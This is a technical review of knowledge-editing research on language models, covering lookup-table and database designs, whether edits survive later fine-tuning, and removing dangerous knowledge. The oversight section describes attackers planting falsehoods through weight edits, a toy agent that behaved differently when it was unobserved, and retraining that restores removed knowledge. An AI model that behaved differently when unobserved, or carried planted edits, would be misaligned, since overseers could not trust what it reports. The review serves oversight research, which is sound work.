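Training the model to follow edits is better supported by the evidence when the model has to reason with the corrections. When entities and relations were both new, even a model with no training for edits used new facts about three times as often when they were in its prompt as when PropMEND, a trained editor, had put them in its weights. A trained editor makes more sense when the correction has to be in the weights, for example because people will download the model and run it without a list of corrections in the prompt.

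No experiment in these papers compares the two approaches fairly. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on the consequences of edits but compared it with a version of MEND trained only on rewordings. A fair test would use the same model and training questions for PropMEND and Learning to Edit, then test both on relations that neither had trained on.

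## Can facts be kept in a part of the system built for editing?

A list of corrections is easy to maintain because each correction has one known place in it. The facts a model learns in pretraining have no such place, so an editor has to choose where to write each change. Two recent designs are meant to give facts a known place from the start, one in a large lookup table inside the network and the other in a database outside it.

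Facts as Experts also kept facts in a separate table, but its weights encoded facts that contradicted the edits. A separate store makes editing easier only if the rest of the model doesn't keep a second copy of the facts, or if the store overrides that copy.

### Engram, a lookup table inside the network

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first design, Engram, in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that transformers waste computation working out what familiar phrases refer to. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, its first layers represent a country, the next ones represent a royal title, and only the sixth layer represents Diana herself. A table could supply that result in one step.

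At every position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. These short sequences are called n-grams. There are far too many possible n-grams to give each its own table row, so Engram uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn an n-gram into a row number. Unrelated n-grams sometimes share a row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram looks up each n-gram in eight separate tables, each with a different hash function, and joins the results into one vector $e$.

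The same words always produce the same $e$, whatever the rest of the text is about. A gate therefore checks whether the vector fits the context:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here $h$ is the current hidden state, $d$ is its length, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the vector doesn't fit, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and little of the vector gets through. Engram then mixes in the outputs from a few earlier positions and adds the result to the hidden state. In DeepSeek's main model, it does this at layers 2 and 15.

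Cheng and colleagues built Engram to make models larger, and their paper includes no editing experiments. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward block into many parts (experts) and use only a few of them for each token, so the model can hold far more weights than it computes with. A lookup table does the same with even less computation. With the total number of weights fixed, models performed best when the table got 20–25% of the weights that are idle for any one token.

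The main comparison is between two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same amount of computation per token. One has 72 experts per layer that it can choose from, and the other has 55 plus a table of 5.7 billion weights. These are their scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
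| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

So the table made the model more capable without extra weights or training. It also hardly slows a model down, because the input text determines which rows are needed, so the system can fetch them in advance. With a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, an 8-billion-weight model generated text 2.8% more slowly.

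### Does the table hold the facts?

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues switched it off in the trained model. Scores on factual questions fell to between 29% (on TriviaQA) and 44% of their earlier level. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given to the model, fell only to between 81% and 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

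Switching off the table doesn't quite show that it stores the model's facts. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the model never trained without the table, so the other layers haven't learned to work without it. The table might also hold the meaning of names rather than facts about them. If later layers need it to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales", removing it would ruin answers about her even if those layers store everything else about her life. The table also brought only small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA and its largest gains in reasoning, which fits badly with the idea that it is a dedicated fact store.

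An editor may not need to know which account is right. ROME writes a new vector at the last token of a name, which changes the model's answer whether or not the fact was stored there. An editor can write to the table in a similar way, with the advantage that a row affects the model only when its n-gram appears in the text.

### How EngramEdit changes a fact

EngramEdit, from October 2026, uses the table in this way. Cai and colleagues tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in an n-gram table. The method has four steps.

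1. The model writes four rewordings of the edited prompt, varying mainly the words just before the subject. Those words matter because an n-gram that ends with a short name also includes what comes before it.
2. A gradient search finds one vector $\delta$ that makes the new answer likely when added to the table's output at the subject's last token. The same $\delta$ has to work for the original prompt and all the rewordings. As in ROME, a penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a".
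3. The editor lists the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at the subject's last token in each phrasing, and notes which phrasings share them.
4. It divides $\delta$ among the vectors for those n-grams.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Let $u_j$ be the change to the vector for n-gram $j$. In each phrasing $p$, the changes to its n-grams should add up to the target $b_p$, which is the $\delta$ of the edit that $p$ belongs to. EngramEdit minimizes

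$$\sum_p \Big\|\sum_{j \in p} u_j - b_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for n-grams that are short or common, because more unrelated texts contain them. Write $A$ for the matrix that has a 1 wherever a phrasing contains an n-gram, $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of penalties, and $B$ for the stacked targets. The solution is then

$$U = (A^TA + \Lambda)^{-1}A^TB$$

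Take an edit that changes where Alex works, with two phrasings that end in "employer of Alex" and "workplace of Alex". To keep the numbers small, suppose each word is one token, the target change is 1, and the editor may change only three vectors: the one for "of Alex", which both phrasings share, and one for each three-word n-gram. If the shared vector moves by $a$ and each specific one by $b$, penalties of 4, 1 and 1 give the total cost

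$$2(a + b - 1)^2 + 4a^2 + 2b^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $b = 2a$ and $5a = 1$, so $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$. With equal penalties of 1, the same steps give $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Penalties | Change to "of Alex" | Change to each longer n-gram | Total in an edited phrasing | Effect on "sister of Alex" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

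The higher penalty protects the unrelated phrase "sister of Alex", which contains only the shared n-gram. But it weakens the edit equally in any new phrasing, such as "boss of Alex", that also matches only the shared n-gram, so the editor needs several rewordings. The penalties in the experiments were much smaller than in this example. For rare n-grams, they were about 0.41 for two tokens and 0.11 for three. With these values, the same calculation moves the shared vector by 0.33 and the specific ones by 0.61, for a total of 0.93.

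The extra penalty on short and common n-grams made little difference, with specificity falling from 85.2% to 84.7% without it. Solving for all phrasings together mattered far more. When Cai and colleagues solved for each phrasing separately, generalization fell from 97.0% to 72.8%.

EngramEdit leaves the original table unchanged and stores each edit separately under its exact n-gram. It adds the edit whenever that n-gram appears, so two n-grams that share a table row don't share an edit. This makes it partly an add-on memory like GRACE, although its keys are pieces of text instead of hidden states.

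### Results after thousands of edits

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. MoEEdit is a locate-then-edit method for mixtures of experts. The figures are in percent.

| Editor | Part of the model it changes | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Experts in one layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | Experts in one layer | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
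| Fine-tuning | Table, at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with rewordings | Table, at the subject | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit, without rewordings | Table, at the subject | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | Table, at the subject | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

The two plain fine-tuning rows are the most useful for judging the architecture. Fine-tuning the experts cut specificity by nearly half, while fine-tuning the table hardly changed it. The two runs used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but most of the protection seems to come from the table and little from EngramEdit's calculations.

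EngramEdit's lead in generalization is smaller than it appears in the paper's main comparison, where the next best editor, MoEEdit, scored 67.1%. EngramEdit was trained on four rewordings of the prompt as well as the original, while the other editors were trained only on the original. With the same rewordings, fine-tuning on the table reached 90.7%, though MoEEdit fell to 59.8%. EngramEdit kept a larger lead on ZsRE, where its generalization with the rewordings was 93.7%, compared with 72.9% for MoEEdit and 64.2% for fine-tuning on the table.

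EngramEdit also did some damage on ZsRE, where 5.3% of its predictions on unrelated questions went from right to wrong, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit. About 87% of its previously correct predictions stayed correct. Because every edit has a known location, Cai and colleagues could trace such errors on CounterFact. About 92% of the new errors occurred in prompts that contained an edited n-gram. In prompts without one, only 0.3% of correct answers became wrong.

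After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Each task had only 100 questions, so small changes mean little, but there was nothing like the collapse seen with ROME and MEMIT. The largest drop was on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning.

### How strict were the tests?

On CounterFact, EngramEdit passed whenever the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one. On ZsRE, Cai and colleagues compared the model's tokens with the target answer's under teacher forcing. The 99.5% score therefore comes from one of the most lenient tests in use. The model's free text didn't become more repetitive, so editing at least didn't ruin it. But nobody has yet tested EngramEdit with a judge that reads complete answers, with negated prompts, or with the edited statement placed before a question about another subject.

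Only the MQuAKE test required the model to write out an answer, which had to match the reference exactly. The results by question length imply that, overall, EngramEdit got 6.0% of the 3,000 multi-step questions right and fine-tuning 5.7% when the model had to answer at once. When the model could reason step by step first, the implied scores were 25.2% for EngramEdit and 8.5% for fine-tuning, the next-best method. Conflicts among MQuAKE's edits probably lowered all these scores.

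Reasoning helps so much because the table in LongCat-Flash-Lite acts only on the input, before the first layer. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question asks for the country of the world's tallest building. The question doesn't contain "Burj Khalifa", so the edited vectors enter the model only once it has written the name itself. ROME has a similar problem when the model identifies the building too late, but with the table, nothing the model works out silently can trigger an edit.

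Only 2% of CounterFact's rewordings contained none of the n-grams edited for their fact, but these accounted for half of the failures. Using another name for the same subject should cause the same problem, though CounterFact doesn't test this. For example, an edit stored under "Prince" doesn't match any n-gram at the end of "Prince Roger Nelson".

Edits can also interfere with each other when they share an n-gram. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared an edited n-gram with another fact, and they accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits. Several edits about one subject would interfere in the same way, as they do in MEMIT, but CounterFact has few subjects with more than one edit.

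Two further gaps limit what EngramEdit shows about the architecture. LongCat-Flash-Lite has no gate and averages the table's vectors with the ordinary input vector. Cai and colleagues derive a version for gated tables like DeepSeek's but report no experiments with it, although according to their paper both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have gates. They also don't compare a model that has a table with an equally capable model that lacks one, edited in the same way.

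Still, edits in the table are unusually easy to undo. The stored changes for one fact take up fewer than five vectors on average, and switching them off reversed 89% of the successfully edited answers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes reversed none.

### Training a model to look facts up

EngramEdit leaves the old facts in place and overrides them, whereas limited memory language models aim to keep facts out of the weights altogether. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) do this by changing the training text and the training loss.

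They started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest. The result was a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. A lookup now precedes each fact in the text, as in this sentence:

Napoleon was born on [lookup: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

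The date appears twice. The first copy stands for what the database returns, and training ignores it. If $m_t$ is 0 for returned tokens and 1 for all others, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model therefore learns to write the query, whose tokens count toward the training loss, but not to predict the returned date. The second copy of the date does count, but the model can get it right by copying the first, so training does little to make it memorize Napoleon's birthday. After training, the model pauses whenever it has written a query. The system finds the database entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value, and the model continues. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup fails visibly.

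Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million weights, and four ordinary models on the same text without lookups. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token (lower is better), was about 2 points lower on average with real lookups, and fell from 7.7 to 6.3 for the largest model. On FactScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, the largest model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for its ordinary counterpart and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

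The model also correctly completed more factual statements from the T-REx test (58.1% against 52.0%), counting an answer if it appears within the first five words. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), reports almost no gain when only the first token counts (34.6% against 34.5%). A conventional retrieval system, which put four Wikipedia articles in the prompt of a 355-million-weight model, did much better on T-REx than the lookup model of that size (75.8% against 58.7%) but worse on FactScore.

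The models scored about the same on tests of general language ability with and without lookups. That is encouraging, but models this small do poorly on these tests, so a loss would be hard to detect. The known drawbacks are that the training text has to be marked up and the model has to write extra tokens for every query. The method also covers only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

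To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues adapted a Llama model with 1 billion weights to use database lookups and used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They removed the database entries for 5% of the material. By TOFU's statistical test, the model then behaved like one that had never been trained on those authors, and it lost none of its other abilities. NPO, which removes facts by training the weights, weakened the model. Deleting these facts is easier than deleting facts about real people, because the original model couldn't have learned anything about the invented authors.

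### Queries that aren't written in words

A query such as "Napoleon, birth date" has to match the database's wording, and many facts don't fit into three slots. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both restrictions. The model writes a single marker when it needs a fact, and its hidden state at that point serves as the query. The database returns the piece of text whose stored vector is closest to that query. Training moves each stored vector towards the vector for a question that the fact answers and away from the vectors for other questions.

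The table compares models with 360 million weights, all trained on Wikipedia. "Database off" means the Co-LMLM model was prevented from making lookups. The figures are in percent.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Written queries | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
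| Co-LMLM, database off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Perplexity on simple encyclopedia articles was 10.5, compared with 14.0 for the ordinary model, and general language ability again stayed about the same. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, which Feldman and colleagues note is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. The comparison mostly shows how much a database helps, because SimpleQA is meant to measure factual recall without one.

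The added flexibility makes editing harder. The written-query database in principle holds one entry per distinct fact, but Co-LMLM stores a vector for every place where the training text states a fact. This gives about 240 million entries for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion with the web text included. If fifty articles mention a company's chief executive, an editor must find and change fifty entries, and any missed entry could still supply the old name. Each entry records its source document, which should help the editor find them.

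An edit also has no effect if the model doesn't look the fact up. Forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so it sometimes relies on its weights when it should use a lookup. It rarely misused the facts it retrieved.

### What remains after a deletion

In the T-REx column, a model without its database can still complete more than a quarter of the statements. For Zhao and colleagues' largest model, the share was 38.5%. Some of these answers must be guesses, since a model can guess that a person with a French name speaks French, but others could be facts left in the weights.

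In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, also published in July, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this one fact at a time on one of Zhao and colleagues' models. They asked each question three times: with the full database, after deleting the fact and all its listed aliases, and after the same deletion with lookups switched off. A right answer in the last condition can only come from the weights or from luck. The model answered correctly in that condition for 0.11% of 12,228 deletions.

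That is strong evidence against a full second copy of the facts in the weights, the problem that undermined Facts as Experts. It is weaker evidence that the weights contain no trace of them, because a model trained to look everything up may answer badly when it can't, even if its weights retain some trace of the fact. The audit didn't probe the hidden states or retrain the model on related facts, the methods other researchers used to recover supposedly erased knowledge from edited models.

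The model recovered more of the deleted answers through the database. With lookups on, it still gave the right answer for 0.7% of the facts deleted from the original database. Raeesi and Roed also built twelve databases to make deletion harder. Deletion worked worst when other entries led to the same answer in different words. For example, after someone deletes Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States, an entry may still name it as the seat of the United States government. In this kind of database, the model still gave 13.6% of the deleted answers. It had answered only about a third of those questions correctly with the full database, so it could still answer roughly two fifths of the questions it had answered correctly before the deletion.

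In such cases the deletion was arguably incomplete, because the database still contained the fact under another description. Replacing an answer may be safer than deleting it, although the audit didn't test this. A query that matches the corrected entry should return it before any similar entry. However, questions worded like a similar entry that still holds the old answer would return that answer.

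### Keeping the database consistent

Moving facts out of the weights turns part of the editing problem into one of keeping records up to date. Ordinary retrieval systems add new documents without removing the old ones, so a system that has stored the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death may still retrieve a line that calls her Scotland's head of state.

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ERASE, a system that checks stored facts when a new document arrives. It finds the facts most similar to the new text and uses a language model to classify whether the text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. The model then rewrites the contradicted facts if it can infer what is now true, and otherwise marks them as false. Finally, it extracts new facts from the document and stores them. Each fact has a dated history, so the system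 can look up when it stopped being true.

Li and colleagues tested this on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on 100 long conversations between invented people whose lives change. On the news and on conversations that state every change outright, accuracy was 7 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary retrieval for the model Mixtral-8x7B, and 6 to 10 points higher for Llama-3-8B.

In the other conversations, some changes are implied but never stated. Bob says he now works at Google, but nobody says that Jane is no longer his colleague or that Mary, who already works there, now is. ERASE did about as well as ordinary retrieval on these changes. They are the ripple effects that weight editors miss, and storing facts as text doesn't remove them. It may make them easier to handle, though, because logical rules like ChainEdit's could directly rewrite Jane's and Mary's entries in a database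 of entities and relations.

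## What would more editable models change for human oversight?

People who oversee a model could use edits to correct something false it has learned, to remove knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, or to check an explanation of how the model works by changing the part identified in the explanation. A correction has to last and hold wherever the fact matters. A removal has to leave nothing that an attacker could restore. A check is informative only if the edit would have failed if the explanation were wrong. Nearly all editing tests concern encyclopedic facts, such as mother tongues and capital cities, so they are most relevant to corrections.

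### Do corrections survive later training?

Most weight edits don't yet meet the first requirement for a correction, since edited models often give the new answer without using it elsewhere. Even a perfect edit might not last, because developers and users often fine-tune a model again for new tasks.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first released in November 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They applied up to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned the models on questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows edit success in percent for 1,000 ZsRE edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The third column averages the results for LoRA and DoRA, two kinds of add-on matrices.

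| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After training add-on matrices | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.9 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 83.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 44.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 51.0 | 24.4 |

AlphaEdit usually lost the most percentage points, but on Llama 2 it still finished ahead of MEMIT because it had started much higher. Cheng and colleagues report MEND results only for DoRA, where it lost about 18 points on each of four models. The model mattered at least as much as the editor. Training all the weights barely affected the edits to GPT-J but removed most of the edits to Llama 2.

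When fine-tuning erased an edit, the original answer didn't always return. One edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning could also complete an edit that had failed. One edit was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model answered "United States". It gave the edit's false target, "English", only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the same batch had been suppressing "English".

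They think AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because it writes them along directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so later training can overwrite them without increasing its loss. This explains why training wouldn't protect the edits, but not what would damage them. In plain gradient descent, training on text that doesn't use a direction doesn't change the weights along it. LoRA can change them because its add-on matrices start with random input directions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may change the earlier layers, so that the subject's key no longer matches the one AlphaEdit edited.

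One experiment supports the second explanation. After AlphaEdit made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning only the unedited layers cut edit success from 100% to 60.3%, and fine-tuning only the edited layers cut it to 57.8%. Fine-tuning all the layers cut it only to 90.6%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them. That conclusion is doubtful, because their main results for Llama 2 put success after training all layers at 49% to 57%.

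A developer who corrects a model by editing its weights would have to test the corrections again after every round of fine-tuning. No one can rely on fine-tuning to remove harmful edits either, because GPT-J kept nearly all of its edits when all its weights were fine-tuned.

### Removing knowledge by choosing its place in advance

Removing knowledge from a finished model often doesn't last. Proud and Fram found that a little retraining brought back much of a removed ability. Filtering the training data is more reliable. Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. But classifiers miss some harmful text, and a filtered model can't help a vaccine researcher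 who has a good reason to need the missing information.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Gradient Routing* to train on all the data while controlling which weights learn from which text. If everything the model learns about virology ends up in a few known weights, someone can delete those weights later. In a model with 28 million weights, they routed children's stories about forests and trees into extra neurons and then deleted the neurons. When only some of those stories had labels, this removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering the training data did. The model also performed worse on other stories, especially when they routed more text.

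In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words related to virology into 80 entries of the feed-forward blocks in the first eight layers. Deleting these entries raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion at first harmed general ability more than virology. After a short repair on web text, followed by retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on web text.

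Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a less disruptive version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme. They tested it by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia.

1. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 entries in each feed-forward block.
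2. On text labelled as biology, the model predicts the next token with all its weights. Training computes the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights change.
3. On a tenth of the remaining text, training switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to do without them.
4. On all other text, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
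5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient during backpropagation, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers. Masking only the final weight updates avoids this. On the Wikipedia task, the original method ended with about the same losses as a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

The comparison below includes a weak filter, which removes only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes medicine, chemistry and environment. The middle columns give the compute penalty, which is how much less compute (in percent) an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. The penalty should be high for biology and low elsewhere. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps the model needed to match an ordinary one at biology.

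| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge | Steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 350 |

Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Its general knowledge was equivalent to that of a model trained with about 5% less compute (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they used the same compute on fewer subjects. Fine-tuning undid RMU, which removes knowledge after training, in only 50 steps, a seventh as many as it took to undo gradient masking.

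Part of that resistance might come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general ability, and it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. It also recovered biology faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a bilingual model with a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The reserved weights already handled Spanish well, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. Cloud and colleagues call this effect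 absorption.

The masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. That matters if trusted users are meant to get the full version. Looser masking cut this penalty to 30% but made the removal less complete (88%).

### Larger models and several subjects

These models are tiny by current standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 5 billion weights, with a separate removable module for each subject. One model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run produced a model that could closely match any of five models trained separately on filtered data, depending on which modules were on.

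When half of the training text had no labels, the model with its modules removed did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered text did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. With complete labels, the simpler method of training LoRA matrices for each subject on top of a filtered model did about as well as the modules, but the matrices worked less well when several were on at once.

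Removal was more complete in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly been cut off from. The attack used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models. They measured prediction loss, not whether a model could help with a dangerous task, and they don't know whether later training as a chat assistant would weaken the separation.

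All these methods delete whole subjects chosen before pretraining. They don't correct single facts, and they can't remove dangerous knowledge that nobody foresaw. An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against their method, as it does against filtering.

### Checking an explanation by editing

Researchers often test a claim about where a model represents something by editing that place and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the location is necessary for the behaviour, or whether editing somewhere else would work better.

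Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment shows how badly the inference can fail. Well-optimized edits to random attention heads worked as well as edits to the chosen heads. Edits to the chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability of fixed answers instead of what the model writes, so those heads may be related to what the model represents as true. But an overseer who monitored only those heads could miss a change elsewhere that made the model less truthful.

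More editable models could make this worse, because edits might succeed in even more places. A useful check needs edits that work in the predicted place and fail elsewhere, ideally with equal effort spent optimizing both.

Gradient routing is a way to build models whose internal workings are partly known in advance. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed updates for the word "California" into a single entry of the hidden state. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had also become associated with the entry, although the researchers hadn't routed them there. These results don't prove that the rest of the model contains nothing about California. The researchers ran a stricter test on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits, routing the digits 0 to 4 into one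 half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 into the other. A new decoder given only the second half could not reconstruct the digits 0 to 4, so most of the information about them was absent from that half.

### Can edits change goals?

Overseers may care more about what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people when nobody is watching, than about what it knows. There is much less evidence on editing these tendencies than on editing knowledge, and most of it comes from side effects or toy problems.

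Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to move around a five-by-five grid with two targets, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could see which target it had reached only in some episodes, and the network could detect when it was being observed. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when unobserved. They then gave the network two modules, one for each target. In observed episodes, only the module for the target it had reached learned from the outcome. After training, they used the diamond module alone. With 5% of episodes observed, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many observed.

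This is the most direct evidence that training can separate two goal-like behaviours so that someone can later switch one off. But the experimenters knew both behaviours in advance, and the network still had to act sensibly with a module missing. A language model's tendency to deceive may share most of its mechanisms with abilities that people want to keep.

Editing a language model can shift its dispositions, but not in a controlled way. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of editing, reviews experiments in which inserting one biased sentence made a model more biased about other groups too, and others in which inserting one unethical answer led to more unethical answers on unrelated topics. Weakening a model's safety training this way is probably much easier than installing a reliable good disposition. For example, the attempt to change models' attitude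 to reward hacking with invented documents did not stop the wider misbehaviour it was meant to prevent.

### Other people can edit the model too

Anyone with a model's weights can use editing tools to plant falsehoods in it. Youssef and colleagues argue in their position paper that editing suits attackers because the software is free, the cost is low and one example is often enough. Platforms that host downloadable models accept modified versions without checking the changes. A company might then build a product on a model that seems normal but gives false answers on a few subjects.

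They also cite high specificity scores as evidence that edits are hard to notice. Those scores come from lenient tests, so harmful edits probably change more of a model's behavior than attackers intend. Ordinary benchmarks still wouldn't reveal the edits. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), planting misinformation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ROME lowered its scores on four standard tests by at most 1.3 points.

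Current editors may serve attackers better than overseers. A false answer to one common question can do harm even if the model contradicts it elsewhere, but an honest correction has to be consistent. Training models to apply edits more consistently would help overseers, but it would also make planted falsehoods more consistent and so harder to spot.

Youssef and colleagues call for models that resist tampering. This conflicts with making weights easy to edit, since that would make both corrections and attacks easier. A possible solution is to make the weights hard to change and keep correctable facts in an external database, where the operator can control who makes changes. No experiment has tested that combination.

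### Access control, records and detection

For models that run only on a company's servers, the first safeguard is limiting who can change the weights. Removable modules address a different risk, which is that users could get dangerous knowledge from the model. An operator could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. A developer could also delete the module before releasing a model's weights. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

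A record of every edit would let an overseer see who changed what and undo it. None of these studies tests logging, but some of their results suggest what a log should contain. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* reports that weight edits are hard to reverse without the original model, so a developer should keep a copy of it. Publishing the original's checksum would also let users see that a copy had changed, although it wouldn't distinguish a harmful edit from harmless fine-tuning. A record of an edit also doesn't show that the edit fully worked. In the audit of database deletions, the model could still find some deleted facts under other descriptions.

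Detection has more experimental support. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on hidden states and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, even with little training data. But someone has to supply the facts to check, and an overseer usually doesn't know which ones an attacker has changed.

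In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement for simple edits. They trained part of a model on 600 edited weight matrices, each paired with the new answer it contained. Given the matrix from a ROME edit not used in training, it produced the new answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

They could also undo edits without knowing what had changed. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, which a standard method (singular value decomposition) sorts by size:

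$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

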